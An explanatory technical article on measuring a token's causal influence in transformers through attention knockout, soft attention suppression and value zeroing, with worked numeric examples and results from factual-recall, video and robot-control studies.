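# Ablating a token's contribution through attention, and where the method stops working

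## How tokens influence one another in a transformer, and what it means to remove one

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model that has learned this fact continues with "Apple". That prediction may have depended on "Beats", on "owned", or on both. To find out, a researcher can use token ablation, which means removing or weakening one token's influence on the model's computation and measuring how much the output changes.

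The question also matters for security, because programs now paste user queries and retrieved documents into prompts, and some of that text comes from unvetted sources. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied model calls of this kind in 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the inputs never reached the output. A security check that could identify these inputs would raise fewer false alarms.

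How to remove a token depends on how tokens influence one another. In a standard transformer, the architecture of GPT-3 and most language models since, they do so only through attention.

### Positions and the residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector for every position, that is, for every place in the sequence of tokens. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for that vocabulary entry. Each layer then adds two updates to it. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

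$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. After the last layer the model turns the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token. "Apple" therefore comes out of the vector over "by", the last word of the prompt.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer deletes it. By the middle of the network, the vector over "Music" may hold a good deal of information about "Beats", so wiping the vector over "Beats" at that point would be too late to remove the token's influence.

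### What one attention head computes

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their results to the stream. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers of 32 heads, has 1,152 of them. Each head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at every position by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query at position $t$ and the key at position $i$ settle how much $t$ takes from $i$, and the value is what it takes:

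$$s_{ti} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{tj}}}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

Here $s_{ti}$ is the attention score, $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $a_{ti}$ is the attention weight. The softmax converts the scores at each position into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output $o_t$ is therefore a weighted average of value vectors, multiplied by another learned matrix, $W_O$.

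The sums stop at $t$ because the causal mask sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a position receives no information from later positions. Only the last position therefore has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, which is why so many experiments measure their effects there.

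Suppose a head at the third position has scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 for the three tokens it attends to. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so the weights are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the values are the single numbers 0.1, 2 and 1. The weighted average is then 0.06 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.76. The first token has the largest weight but contributes only 0.06, the smallest part of the total.

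Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that lets one position affect another. The MLP computes its update for a position from the vector at that position alone. Normalisation, a rescaling step before each sublayer, uses only the entries of the vector it rescales. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a zero-layer transformer, which has no attention to move information and so can only predict the next token from the current one. It amounts to a table of which tokens tend to follow which.

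Xu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A small change to the vector at an earlier position $s$ can alter a head's output at $t$ in two ways, through the value (what $t$ receives) or through the key (how much weight $t$ gives to $s$). For a small enough change, the two effects simply add up:

$$\Delta o_t \approx a_{ts}\, W_O \big( \Delta v_s + \Delta s_{ts}\,(v_s - \bar{o}_t) \big)$$

Here $\Delta v_s$ is the change in the value, $\Delta s_{ts}$ is the change in the attention score caused by the new key, and $\bar{o}_t$ is the weighted average of values before $W_O$. The whole expression is multiplied by the attention weight $a_{ts}$, so when that weight is zero, a small change at $s$ has no effect at $t$. Applying this result layer by layer, they prove that a token has no such local effect on a later position unless a path of attention connects the two. They also checked the proof by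 machine.

### Why researchers do not simply read off the weights

Every small influence has an attention weight as a factor, so looking at the weights seems like an easy substitute for an experiment. People have argued since 2019 about whether it works.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained text classifiers and question-answering models with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in output when they left the word out. On film reviews, the rank correlations were about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They also searched for different weights that gave the same prediction, and often found them. One negative review kept its score of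 0.01 when they moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and it is unlikely that both words were the reason for that score.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second experiment, because the component that computes attention weights is trained with the rest of the model, and weights that a researcher swaps in by hand, separately for each review, are not weights the model would produce. Attention, they wrote, gives "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". They also fed the trained weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On a task of finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital records, this network reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.75, against 0.40 with uniform weights. Weights from a model trained to attend differently did worse than the originals on three of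 the four datasets. The trained weights are therefore not arbitrary, but these results don't show what would happen if a given token were removed.

One difficulty is that the vector at a position also contains information from other tokens. A BiLSTM mixes each word with its neighbours before attention is applied. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that does no mixing, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) found that setting the highest weights to zero had little impact in many cases, and that the results also depended markedly on how much context the vectors had absorbed. In a transformer, every layer after the first attends to vectors that earlier attention has mixed.

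The other part is the size of the value vector, as in the small example above. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the length of each value vector, after multiplication by the output matrix, in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. The separator token that marks the end of a passage gets very large weights, but its transformed value vectors are short, which largely cancels the effect of the weights. Long value vectors can also offset small weights. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) penalised a classifier during training for attending to gendered pronouns. The task was hard to solve without them, and a model trained on text without pronouns reached only 66.8% accuracy. Under the penalty, the share of attention on the pronouns fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, but accuracy only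 fell from 100% to 99.2%. In models where the information could not take another route, the vectors for the penalised words tended to grow and so offset the low weights.

The dispute is not quite over. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong, and that a filtered version of the attention matrix does play a causal role in the output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. But a researcher who wants to know what one token did in one forward pass doesn't need to resolve the dispute, because she can block the token and see how the output changes.

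### Edge ablation, source ablation and deletion

A circuit is a small part of a network that produces some behaviour, and it exists only relative to the interventions used to establish it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the phrase "under specified interventions" in its definition. A token's effect also depends on the intervention, because "removing" the token can mean quite different things.

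An attention edge connects one position, the reader, to another position it attends to, the source, in one layer. Edge ablation blocks the flow of information from a source to one reader, while source ablation blocks it to all later positions. Researchers usually do both with attention knockout, which masks the edges they choose in the same way the causal mask blocks attention to later positions.

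Suppose each word of "Beats Music is owned by" is one token. Edge ablation between "by" and "Beats" stops the last token from attending to the first. But "Music" can still attend to "Beats", and "by" can still attend to "Music", so an indirect route remains. If the prediction stays the same, the researcher has learnt little more than that the model did not need the direct connection. Source ablation of "Beats" stops all four later words from attending to it, and if it covers every layer, no route from "Beats" to "by" remains. The difference between the two methods varies in practice. For whole inputs to a prompt, Xu and colleagues found that the direct route carried a median of 71% of the effect of removal in Qwen3-8B.

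Deleting the word from the prompt is a different operation again. The model now gets "Music is owned by", a different text with a different natural continuation, and every remaining word moves up one place. Deletion may also change the remaining tokens. For example, removing the comma from "1,200" leaves "1200", which the tokeniser may split differently. Source ablation leaves the other tokens and their positions unchanged.

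Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, gave models a list of facts followed by updates, then asked about the facts as they stood before the updates. In one condition, the model processed the whole history normally, and they blocked the outdated records only while it read the question and answered. Qwen3-32B still got 82.3% of 600 such questions right, because later vectors already carried information from the records. When they recomputed those vectors with the records hidden and all positions fixed, which amounts to source ablation, accuracy fell to 44.8%. Deleting the records from the text gave 41.3%. Shifting the positions without recomputing anything left accuracy at 82.2%.

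Source ablation and deletion gave similar results there. The large difference was between blocking only the last tokens from attending to the records and blocking all tokens from doing so. This may not hold for single tokens, because removing one word, unlike removing a complete record, often makes the text unreadable.

### Measuring the change

The simplest measure of the ablation's effect is the relative change in the answer's probability, which Geva and colleagues report. If "Apple" has probability $p$ in the normal run and $p'$ after the ablation, the relative change is $(p' - p)/p$. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 and a fall from 0.004 to 0.003 are both relative changes of −25%, which is one reason to restrict the test to prompts the model answers correctly, as they did.

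Relative change ignores what happens to every other token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the entire output distribution $P$ of the normal run with the distribution $Q$ after the ablation:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose only three continuations are possible, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 before the ablation and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after it. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0 ≈ 0.12. If the ablation instead leaves the answer at 0.8 but moves the other two to 0.19 and 0.01, the relative change in the answer's probability is zero, but the divergence is about 0.17, larger than in the first case. The order of $P$ and $Q$ also matters, and swapping them in the first case gives 0.16.

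A result near zero on either measure can be weak evidence that the model didn't use the input. Xu and colleagues prove that if the answer has a probability of at least $m$ both with and without the input, removing the input changes the answer's log-probability by at most $(1-m)/m$, which is about 0.01 when $m$ is 0.99. The probability can easily stay high when the prompt contains the same content twice, because removing one copy leaves the other. On duplicated content, removing inputs one at a time distinguished used from unused inputs with an area under the ROC curve of 54.0 to 68.8, where guessing gives 50.

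They also construct a head that gives a token a weight of about two in a billion, but would give nearly all the weight to a different token in the same position, flipping the output. Blocking the original token in this head would change almost nothing, even though the output depends on which token is there. This is a worst case, however. In Qwen3-8B, each of 11,746 inputs that did reach the output got a weight of 0.01 or more from at least 11 heads.

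### Models with few attention layers

This account assumes that attention is the only route between positions, which is no longer true of many current models. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, identify Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H as hybrid models, which keep a few softmax-attention layers and use recurrent layers for the rest. A recurrent layer updates a fixed-size memory at each token. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every softmax layer, and the Granite models they studied have only four softmax layers out of 40. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports 54 recurrent layers and 10 attention layers for the largest Nemotron-H, and *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that full-attention layers are also a minority in Kimi-K3. In these models,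 a token that no later position attends to may still affect all of them through the recurrent memory.

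## Blocking attention before the softmax

Attention knockout blocks attention between two positions by changing the attention mask. Geva and colleagues proposed it to find out how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

### The procedure

The researcher first picks a reader and a source. For factual prompts, the reader is usually the last position, and the source can be one token or a group, such as "Beats" and "Music".

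She then edits the mask. Every head adds a mask entry $M_{ti}$ to each attention score before the softmax:

$$a_{ti} = \frac{e^{s_{ti} + M_{ti}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{tj} + M_{tj}}}$$

The entry is normally minus infinity for later positions and zero for the rest. A knockout adds one more exception. For reader $r$ and source $c$, it sets $M_{rc} = -\infty$ in every head of the chosen layer. (Changing the entry in a single head would test that head alone.)

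The earlier head had scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, whose exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1. Its values were 0.1, 2 and 1, and its output was 0.76. Blocking the second token changes the exponentials to 6, 0 and 1, so the weights become 0.86, 0 and 0.14, and the output falls to about 0.23. The other two weights grow because the softmax still makes all the weights sum to one. Setting the second score to zero instead would have left the token with a weight of 1/8, because the exponential of zero is one.

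If an edge is cut in only one layer, the reading position can still attend to the source in the next. Geva and colleagues therefore block the same edges in a window of $k$ consecutive layers centred on layer $\ell$. With a window of nine, the result for layer 20 comes from blocking the edges in layers 16 to 24. They rerun the prompt for each $\ell$ and plot the relative change in the answer's probability against $\ell$.

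The rest of the forward pass runs as usual. Other positions still attend to the source, and the reading position still attends to it in layers outside the window. A drop therefore means that the model needed the direct connection between those positions in the blocked layers. A flat curve is less informative because information can still travel by other routes, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge.

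Knockout differs from causal tracing, an older method in which the researcher corrupts the input and then restores individual vectors to see which ones bring the answer back. Researchers use causal tracing to find where information is located and knockout to find where it moves.

### What the experiment on factual recall found

Geva and colleagues ran knockouts on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). The prompts came from COUNTERFACT, a collection of short factual statements with the last part missing. They kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They measured the probability of the answer's first token, which for "Washington" may be "Wash".

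For each prompt, they blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music"), to the other earlier tokens ("is owned"), or to itself, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the drop occurring in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation ("owned by") first and then the relevant information about Beats Music.

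A second set of knockouts, in GPT-2, tested which part of the subject matters by blocking attention to all but one of its tokens. The prediction usually survived if the last subject token was left open, but its probability typically fell by 50–100% if an earlier one was left open instead. This makes sense because, under the causal mask, only the last subject token can attend to the whole name.

Geva and colleagues argue that the model reads the subject only in the upper layers because the earlier layers are gathering facts about it. They converted the vector at the last subject token into a ranking of vocabulary entries and checked how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top entries in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Cancelling the updates from ten consecutive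 early MLPs at that position cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

The last position then has to extract one fact from this collection. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the last position ranked the model's answer first. This fell to 30.2% when attention to the subject was blocked and to 31.5% when attention to the non-subject tokens was blocked. It was 44.4% when the last position could attend only to itself and the last subject token. In the cases where an attention update ranked the answer first, the answer's average rank in the subject's own vector was about 1,000, so attention does more than copy an answer that already ranks high.

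In this account, early MLPs enrich the subject, the relation reaches the last position, and then upper attention layers extract the answer. The knockouts support the order of the last two steps, and the evidence for the first comes from other interventions. Geva and colleagues note that reading a vector as a ranking of words is only an approximation, particularly in early layers.

Part of the measured drop came from blocking the first position of the prompt, which did a lot of damage whichever token stood there, as is typical of attention sinks. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first position always open, the largest drop from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the non-subject tokens in layers 5 to 20 had caused a steady drop of about 20%, which shrank to less than 5%. The separate peaks for relation and subject remained, so the order of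 events is a more robust finding than the percentages.

Information about the subject moved in the same layers whether or not the subject came first in the prompt. Blocking attention to the relation had a larger and more spread-out effect when the relation came first, but the blocked tokens then included the first token of the prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and both are tiny by current standards, so there is no reason to expect the same layer numbers or percentages in a 2026 model. More recent studies that use knockout on video and robot models test how well the method carries over to other tasks, but they do not change the account of factual recall.

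### How the window shapes the curve

Geva and colleagues repeated the analysis with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Wider windows caused larger drops, and the two peaks appeared at nearly every width. The exception was in GPT-2, where blocking attention to the relation in a single layer had no noticeable effect. They suggest that the model processes this information over several layers.

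Suppose, for example, that the last position needs one piece of information from the subject and can pick it up equally well in layer 20, 21 or 22. Blocking any one of these layers changes nothing, so a single-layer sweep gives a flat line. A three-layer window removes the information only when centred on layer 21. A nine-layer window removes it at every centre from 18 to 24, which gives a dip seven layers wide. All three curves come from the same model, but only the nine-layer curve might lead a reader to think that the subject matters over a long stretch of the network.

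The depth of a dip therefore depends on both the model and the window size. A nine-layer window covers about 19% of GPT-2's layers and a five-layer window covers about 18% of GPT-J's, so those two curves are roughly comparable. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, also used nine-layer windows to study language models that answer questions about videos, but their main model has 32 layers, so each window covers 28% of it. They found only marginal drops with single-layer windows and clear drops with windows of 5, 9 and 13 layers.

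In the next experiment, the block of layers with knocked-out edges grew with each run. One series started at the first layer and extended up, and another started at the last layer and extended down. Accuracy fell substantially only while the growing block was taking in early-to-middle layers. This is good evidence that the information moves in those layers, because a block that reaches the end of the network leaves no later layer in which the same edges could make up for the loss.

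*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) helps locate dependencies in models that control robots by comparing the effect of blocking an attention edge in every layer with the effect of blocking it in local windows of layers. If blocking the edge everywhere is destructive but blocking it in any one window has only a mild effect, the dependency is probably spread across the network. If blocking it in one narrow window already causes a large drop, those layers are a candidate bottleneck.

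### Weakening attention instead of blocking it

Knockout is all or nothing. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, describe a softer method, which multiplies every attention score for one token by the same factor, in all heads and all layers:

$$\tilde{s}_{ti} = (1 - f)\, s_{ti} \quad \text{for every reader } t$$

They use $f = 0.9$ throughout, which shrinks each score to a tenth of its size. This is a soft version of source ablation. A negative $f$ increases the scores, and they show that this can steer a continuation towards a chosen word in the prompt.

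To rank the tokens of a prompt, AtMan first runs the model normally and records the cross-entropy of a target continuation, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of its probability. It then runs the prompt once per input token, with that token suppressed, and records how much the cross-entropy changes. In an example from Deiseroth and colleagues, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The normal cross-entropy is 1.72, a probability of about 0.18. Suppressing "burgers" gives the highest score, 14.2, so it ranks first.

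Multiplying a negative score by a factor between 0 and 1 raises the token's weight, although the aim is to suppress it. Suppose a reader's scores for three tokens are 2, −3 and 0. The second token gets a weight of 0.6%. Multiplying its score by 0.1 gives −0.3 and raises the weight to about 8%, nearly fourteen times as much. Deiseroth and colleagues do not discuss this case. They set a threshold to prevent "a flip of the sign", but it applies to a similarity measure that they use for images, and the attention scores themselves can still be negative.

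The problem is that zero has no special meaning in a softmax. Adding 10 to all three scores gives 12, 7 and 10 and leaves the weights unchanged. But shrinking the second score from 7 to 0.7 now lowers its weight, from 0.6% to about 0.001%. So shrinking a score can raise or lower its weight, depending on an offset that doesn't affect the normal output.

Adding a constant to the score avoids this. For a factor $g$ between 0 and 1,

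$$e^{s + \ln g} = g\, e^{s}$$

so adding $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$ cuts the exponential to a tenth whatever the sign of the score. With $g = 0$ the added term is minus infinity, and the method becomes ordinary source ablation. Deiseroth and colleagues tried an additive version of this kind in an appendix. On images it did slightly better than multiplication when they suppressed one token at a time. It did slightly worse when they suppressed similar tokens together, which is how they handle images in their main results, so they kept the multiplication. For measuring what a single text token contributed, the additive version looks like the safer choice.

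AtMan was tested on text with GPT-J and SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers appear in a given paragraph. A good ranking should put most of its relevance on the answer's tokens. Precision, defined here as the average share of relevance on those tokens, was 73.7% for AtMan and 72.7% for the best competing method, a gradient method designed for transformers that had slightly better recall. Two general-purpose gradient methods reached 51.7% and 49.5%.

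AtMan's lead was larger on images. The model was MAGMA, which turns a picture into tokens that a language model can process, and the task was to find the region showing a named object in 27,871 pictures. Its precision was 65.5%, against 60.5% for the best alternative. An object usually covers several image tokens, so if only one is suppressed, the model can still get the information from the others, as with duplicated text. Deiseroth and colleagues therefore also suppress the tokens whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that of the chosen token.

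In their tests on a sample of these pictures, masking tokens completely always did worse than shrinking their attention scores. But the benchmark measures agreement with regions that people marked, and a model may rely on something else in the picture, so this result doesn't show that soft suppression is the better measure of causal influence. Restricting the suppression to one layer also lowered the benchmark scores, much as single-layer knockouts tend to have small effects.

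AtMan needs about as much memory as a normal forward pass, while the gradient method needed more than twice as much. Its drawback is computation time, since ranking every token of a 1,024-token prompt takes 1,024 extra forward passes, although these can run in parallel.

### Recent uses and the need for controls

Any knockout disturbs the model to some degree, because it forces attention into a pattern that never occurred in training. A drop in accuracy could come mostly from this disturbance rather than from losing the information on the blocked edges. A control knockout tests for this by blocking other edges in the same way. If the control does little harm, the disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the original drop.

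Kim and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model for still images, on questions about videos. It receives eight frames of 144 tokens each, followed by the question. They chose five tasks from TVBench, a benchmark designed so that a single frame is not enough, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly. Then they blocked the tokens of each frame from attending to earlier frames. (Readers who compare papers should watch the names: Geva and colleagues call the reader the "source" position, while Kim and colleagues use that word for the position the reader attends to.)

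Blocking these edges in the first half of the layers reduced accuracy by 18.0 to 60.8 percentage points, depending on the task. The loss was smallest on the task about scene order and largest on counting moving objects. In open-ended answers, the model described a person standing up as sitting down, and a sphere moving right as moving left. Blocking the same edges in the second half of the layers reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points.

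The second result is a well-matched control because it removes the same connections in the same number of layers. It shows that the damage from blocking attention between frames depends on which layers are blocked. When Kim and colleagues blocked attention between frames in the original image model, its answers mostly changed little, so the dependence on this attention appears to come from the training on videos.

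They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the edges that their knockouts had marked as important. This left 42% of all attention edges in the 7B model, and accuracy on TVBench fell only from 51.5% to 51.2%. Keeping a random 42% lowered it to 40.1%. On TOMATO, a second video benchmark, accuracy was 30.2% for the full model, 29.2% with the selected edges and 23.1% with the random ones. The random control matches the number of edges but not how much attention they carry, and it removes many of the important ones. It therefore shows that the selection is much better than chance, but the stronger evidence is that the model kept nearly all of its accuracy with more than half of its edges removed.

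Knockout can also raise an answer's probability. In the multiple-choice tasks, blocking the last position from attending to the wrong option sometimes made the right one more likely, presumably because the choice had become easier. Kim and colleagues used the same effect to study mistakes. When the model had answered a question about opposite actions incorrectly, blocking attention between frames sometimes made the wrong answer less likely, which suggests that the error arose when the model combined frames. In other cases it made the wrong answer more likely, which they attribute to the model's reliance on what single frames show.

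Shi and colleagues used knockout on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They measured the effect by whether the simulated robot completed its task. Their two main models were $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA, which they ran on four sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 200 attempts per set. The table gives the success rates, in percent, when the tokens that produce the action could not attend to the text or to the images in any layer.

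| Model | Blocked for the action tokens | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | nothing | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | nothing | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | images | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

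The two models depend on different connections. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the action tokens need the images but, outside LIBERO-10, can do without direct access to the text. OpenVLA fails completely without the text but keeps some of its ability without the images. Its prompt comes after the image, so the text positions have already attended to the image before the model produces an action. In local knockouts on LIBERO-10, hiding the images around one critical layer cut $\pi_{0.5}$'s success to 4%, while OpenVLA had broader vulnerable regions.

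As controls, Shi and colleagues blocked tokens that should matter less. Hiding the instruction tokens from the action tokens lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s performance by 1.3 points, compared with 95.9 for the images. Hiding a newline token lowered OpenVLA's performance by 0.4 points, compared with 70.5 for the prompt. They conclude that the collapses are specific to the pathways they blocked.

These controls are weaker than the comparison between halves of the video model. The interventions differ greatly in size, because a newline is one token and a camera image is many. The 1.3 points are also hard to reconcile with the table, where blocking the text lowers $\pi_{0.5}$'s average by almost 14 points, nearly all of it due to LIBERO-10. One possible explanation is that the text condition in the table also hid formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the sequence.

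Another of their results shows that a large drop in success can have a cause other than missing information. While $\pi_{0.5}$ was processing its input, Shi and colleagues stopped the image and instruction tokens from attending to each other. Success on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.5% to zero. When they also stopped the action tokens from attending to the text, success rose to 71.5%. The second knockout could only remove information, so missing information cannot explain the total failure. Perhaps text vectors formed without access to the images were so unusual that they misled the action tokens. The other three task sets showed no such recovery, and on the Object tasks the second knockout lowered success from 71.5% to 46.0%.

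## What softmax normalisation does to the result

As the earlier example showed, a knockout also raises the weights of the tokens it doesn't block. The head's output therefore changes both because the blocked token is gone and because the remaining tokens count for more. In some heads, the second cause has the larger effect.

### Masking a source and zeroing it

Consider one head at one reading position, and let $o$ be its weighted average of values, before the output matrix. One source has weight $a$ and value $v$. It contributes $av$, and all the other tokens together contribute $o - av$. If the researcher masks the source before the softmax, the other weights, which summed to $1 - a$, grow by a factor of $1/(1-a)$:

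$$o_{\text{mask}} = \frac{o - av}{1 - a}, \qquad o_{\text{mask}} - o = \frac{a\,(o - v)}{1 - a}$$

An appendix to *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) gives the general rule that masking with minus infinity is the same as zeroing the masked tokens' weights after the softmax and dividing the remaining weights by their sum.

The researcher can also leave out the division. She sets the weight to zero after the softmax, or replaces the value with zero, and leaves everything else as it was. For one head and one reader, both come to the same thing:

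$$o_{\text{zero}} = o - av, \qquad o_{\text{zero}} - o = -av$$

The masked output is the zeroed output divided by $1 - a$, where $a$ is the source's attention weight. The division hardly changes the output when the weight is 0.01, but makes it ten times as large when the weight is 0.9.

Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their values are 0, 5 and 2. The normal output is 0 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The table shows the output after each intervention.

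| Intervention | First token (weight 0.7, value 0) | Second token (weight 0.2, value 5) | Third token (weight 0.1, value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking before the softmax | 4.0 | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| Zeroing the weight or the value | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Zeroing and masking give nearly the same result for the second token but very different results for the first. Zeroing the first token doesn't change the output, because that token contributed nothing to it. Masking it more than triples the output, because the other two tokens now share all of the attention weight.

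Masking a token gives the output the head would have computed without that token, with all other scores unchanged. Zeroing the token's value shows how much that value added to the actual output. The amounts found by zeroing (0, 1 and 0.2) add up to the normal output, but the effects of masking (+2.8, −0.95 and −0.09) do not add up to anything useful.

Masking can also have a smaller effect than zeroing. If all three tokens had the value 3, the output would be 3. Masking any one of them would not change that, but zeroing the first token would lower the output to 0.9. Masking correctly shows that the head could do without the first token, while zeroing correctly shows that most of the output came from it.

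Normalisation matters for the experiment in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, where Serrano and Smith set a text classifier's highest attention weight to zero, renormalised the rest and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. The classifiers read a document as a series of sentences and typically attended to ten or fewer. In only 7.6% to 12.2% of cases across four datasets, removing the top weight changed the decision but removing the random one didn't. In 84.2% to 89.6%, neither removal changed it.

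Serrano and Smith found this startling, and it is evidence against treating the top weight as the reason for a decision. But they renormalised the remaining weights after each removal. If most sentences of a bad review are negative, removing the top one shifts its weight to others that favour the same verdict, so $o - v$ is small and the output barely changes, even if the removed sentence contributed more than any other.

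### Influence through the key

The first token in the example has a value of zero and still affects the output, because its key attracts weight that would otherwise go to other tokens. This is the part of Xu and colleagues' formula for small changes that comes from the key, and it follows from the softmax. If the score of one source changes slightly, the weight $a_i$ of each token changes at the rate $a_i(\delta_i - a)$, where $\delta_i$ is 1 for that source and 0 for all other tokens. Multiplying by the values and adding up gives

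$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s} = a\,(v - o)$$

The output changes by 0.2 × (5 − 1.2) = 0.76 per unit of the second token's score, and by 0.7 × (0 − 1.2) = −0.84 per unit of the first token's score. A small change in the first token's score therefore moves the output slightly more than the same change in the second's, even though the first token has no content and the second supplies most of the output.

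Xu and colleagues also bound the combined effect of the key and the value:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial o_t}{\partial x_s} \right\| \;\le\; a_{ts}\, \|W_O\| \left( \|W_V\| + \frac{\|v_s - \bar{o}_t\|\, \|q_t\|\, \|W_K\|}{\sqrt{d}} \right)$$

The left side is the sensitivity of the head's output at $t$ to the normalised vector at $s$. The first term in the brackets comes from the value and the second from the key. A source with a tiny weight $a_{ts}$ therefore has little local influence unless the bracketed expression is huge. Masking the source changes the output by the derivative $a\,(v - o)$ multiplied by $-1/(1 - a)$, so this effect is also zero when the weight is zero.

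There is no matching lower bound. Xu and colleagues show that a head can put nearly all its weight on a token that has no effect, for instance because the head's value and output matrices multiply to zero. Heads can also cancel each other. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a head gives one input a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4. Another head attends to the first input and writes the exact opposite of that input's contribution through the first head. Every head gives the first input at least as much weight as the second, yet only the second input affects the output.

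A natural fix is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT. Xu and colleagues tried this when predicting which inputs Qwen3-8B uses in its output, but it did not improve accuracy. They had already trained a classifier on the separate weights of all 1,152 heads, and it may have learned which heads to ignore.

### Attention sinks

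A token with a large weight and little content, like the first one in the example, is called an attention sink. In language models, the sink is usually the first token of the text.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, attributes sinks to the rule that the weights sum to one. For example, a head that attends to earlier mentions of a name often has none to attend to, but it still has to put its full weight somewhere. Trained models put it on a fixed position and learn to make the value there small, so that the head adds little to the residual stream. In a 124-million-parameter model that Wang trained, the value vectors at the first position were on average 0.42 times as long as those at later positions. In a 350-million-parameter model, the ratio was 0.36.

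There is good evidence that normalisation causes attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a task built around a trigger token, a softmax model with low loss must have a strong sink at every position other than the trigger. A trained single-layer model put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at these positions. An otherwise identical model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, reached similar accuracy and gave the first token almost no weight. The task is small and artificial, though, and the proof doesn't show that every sink in a large model serves the same purpose.

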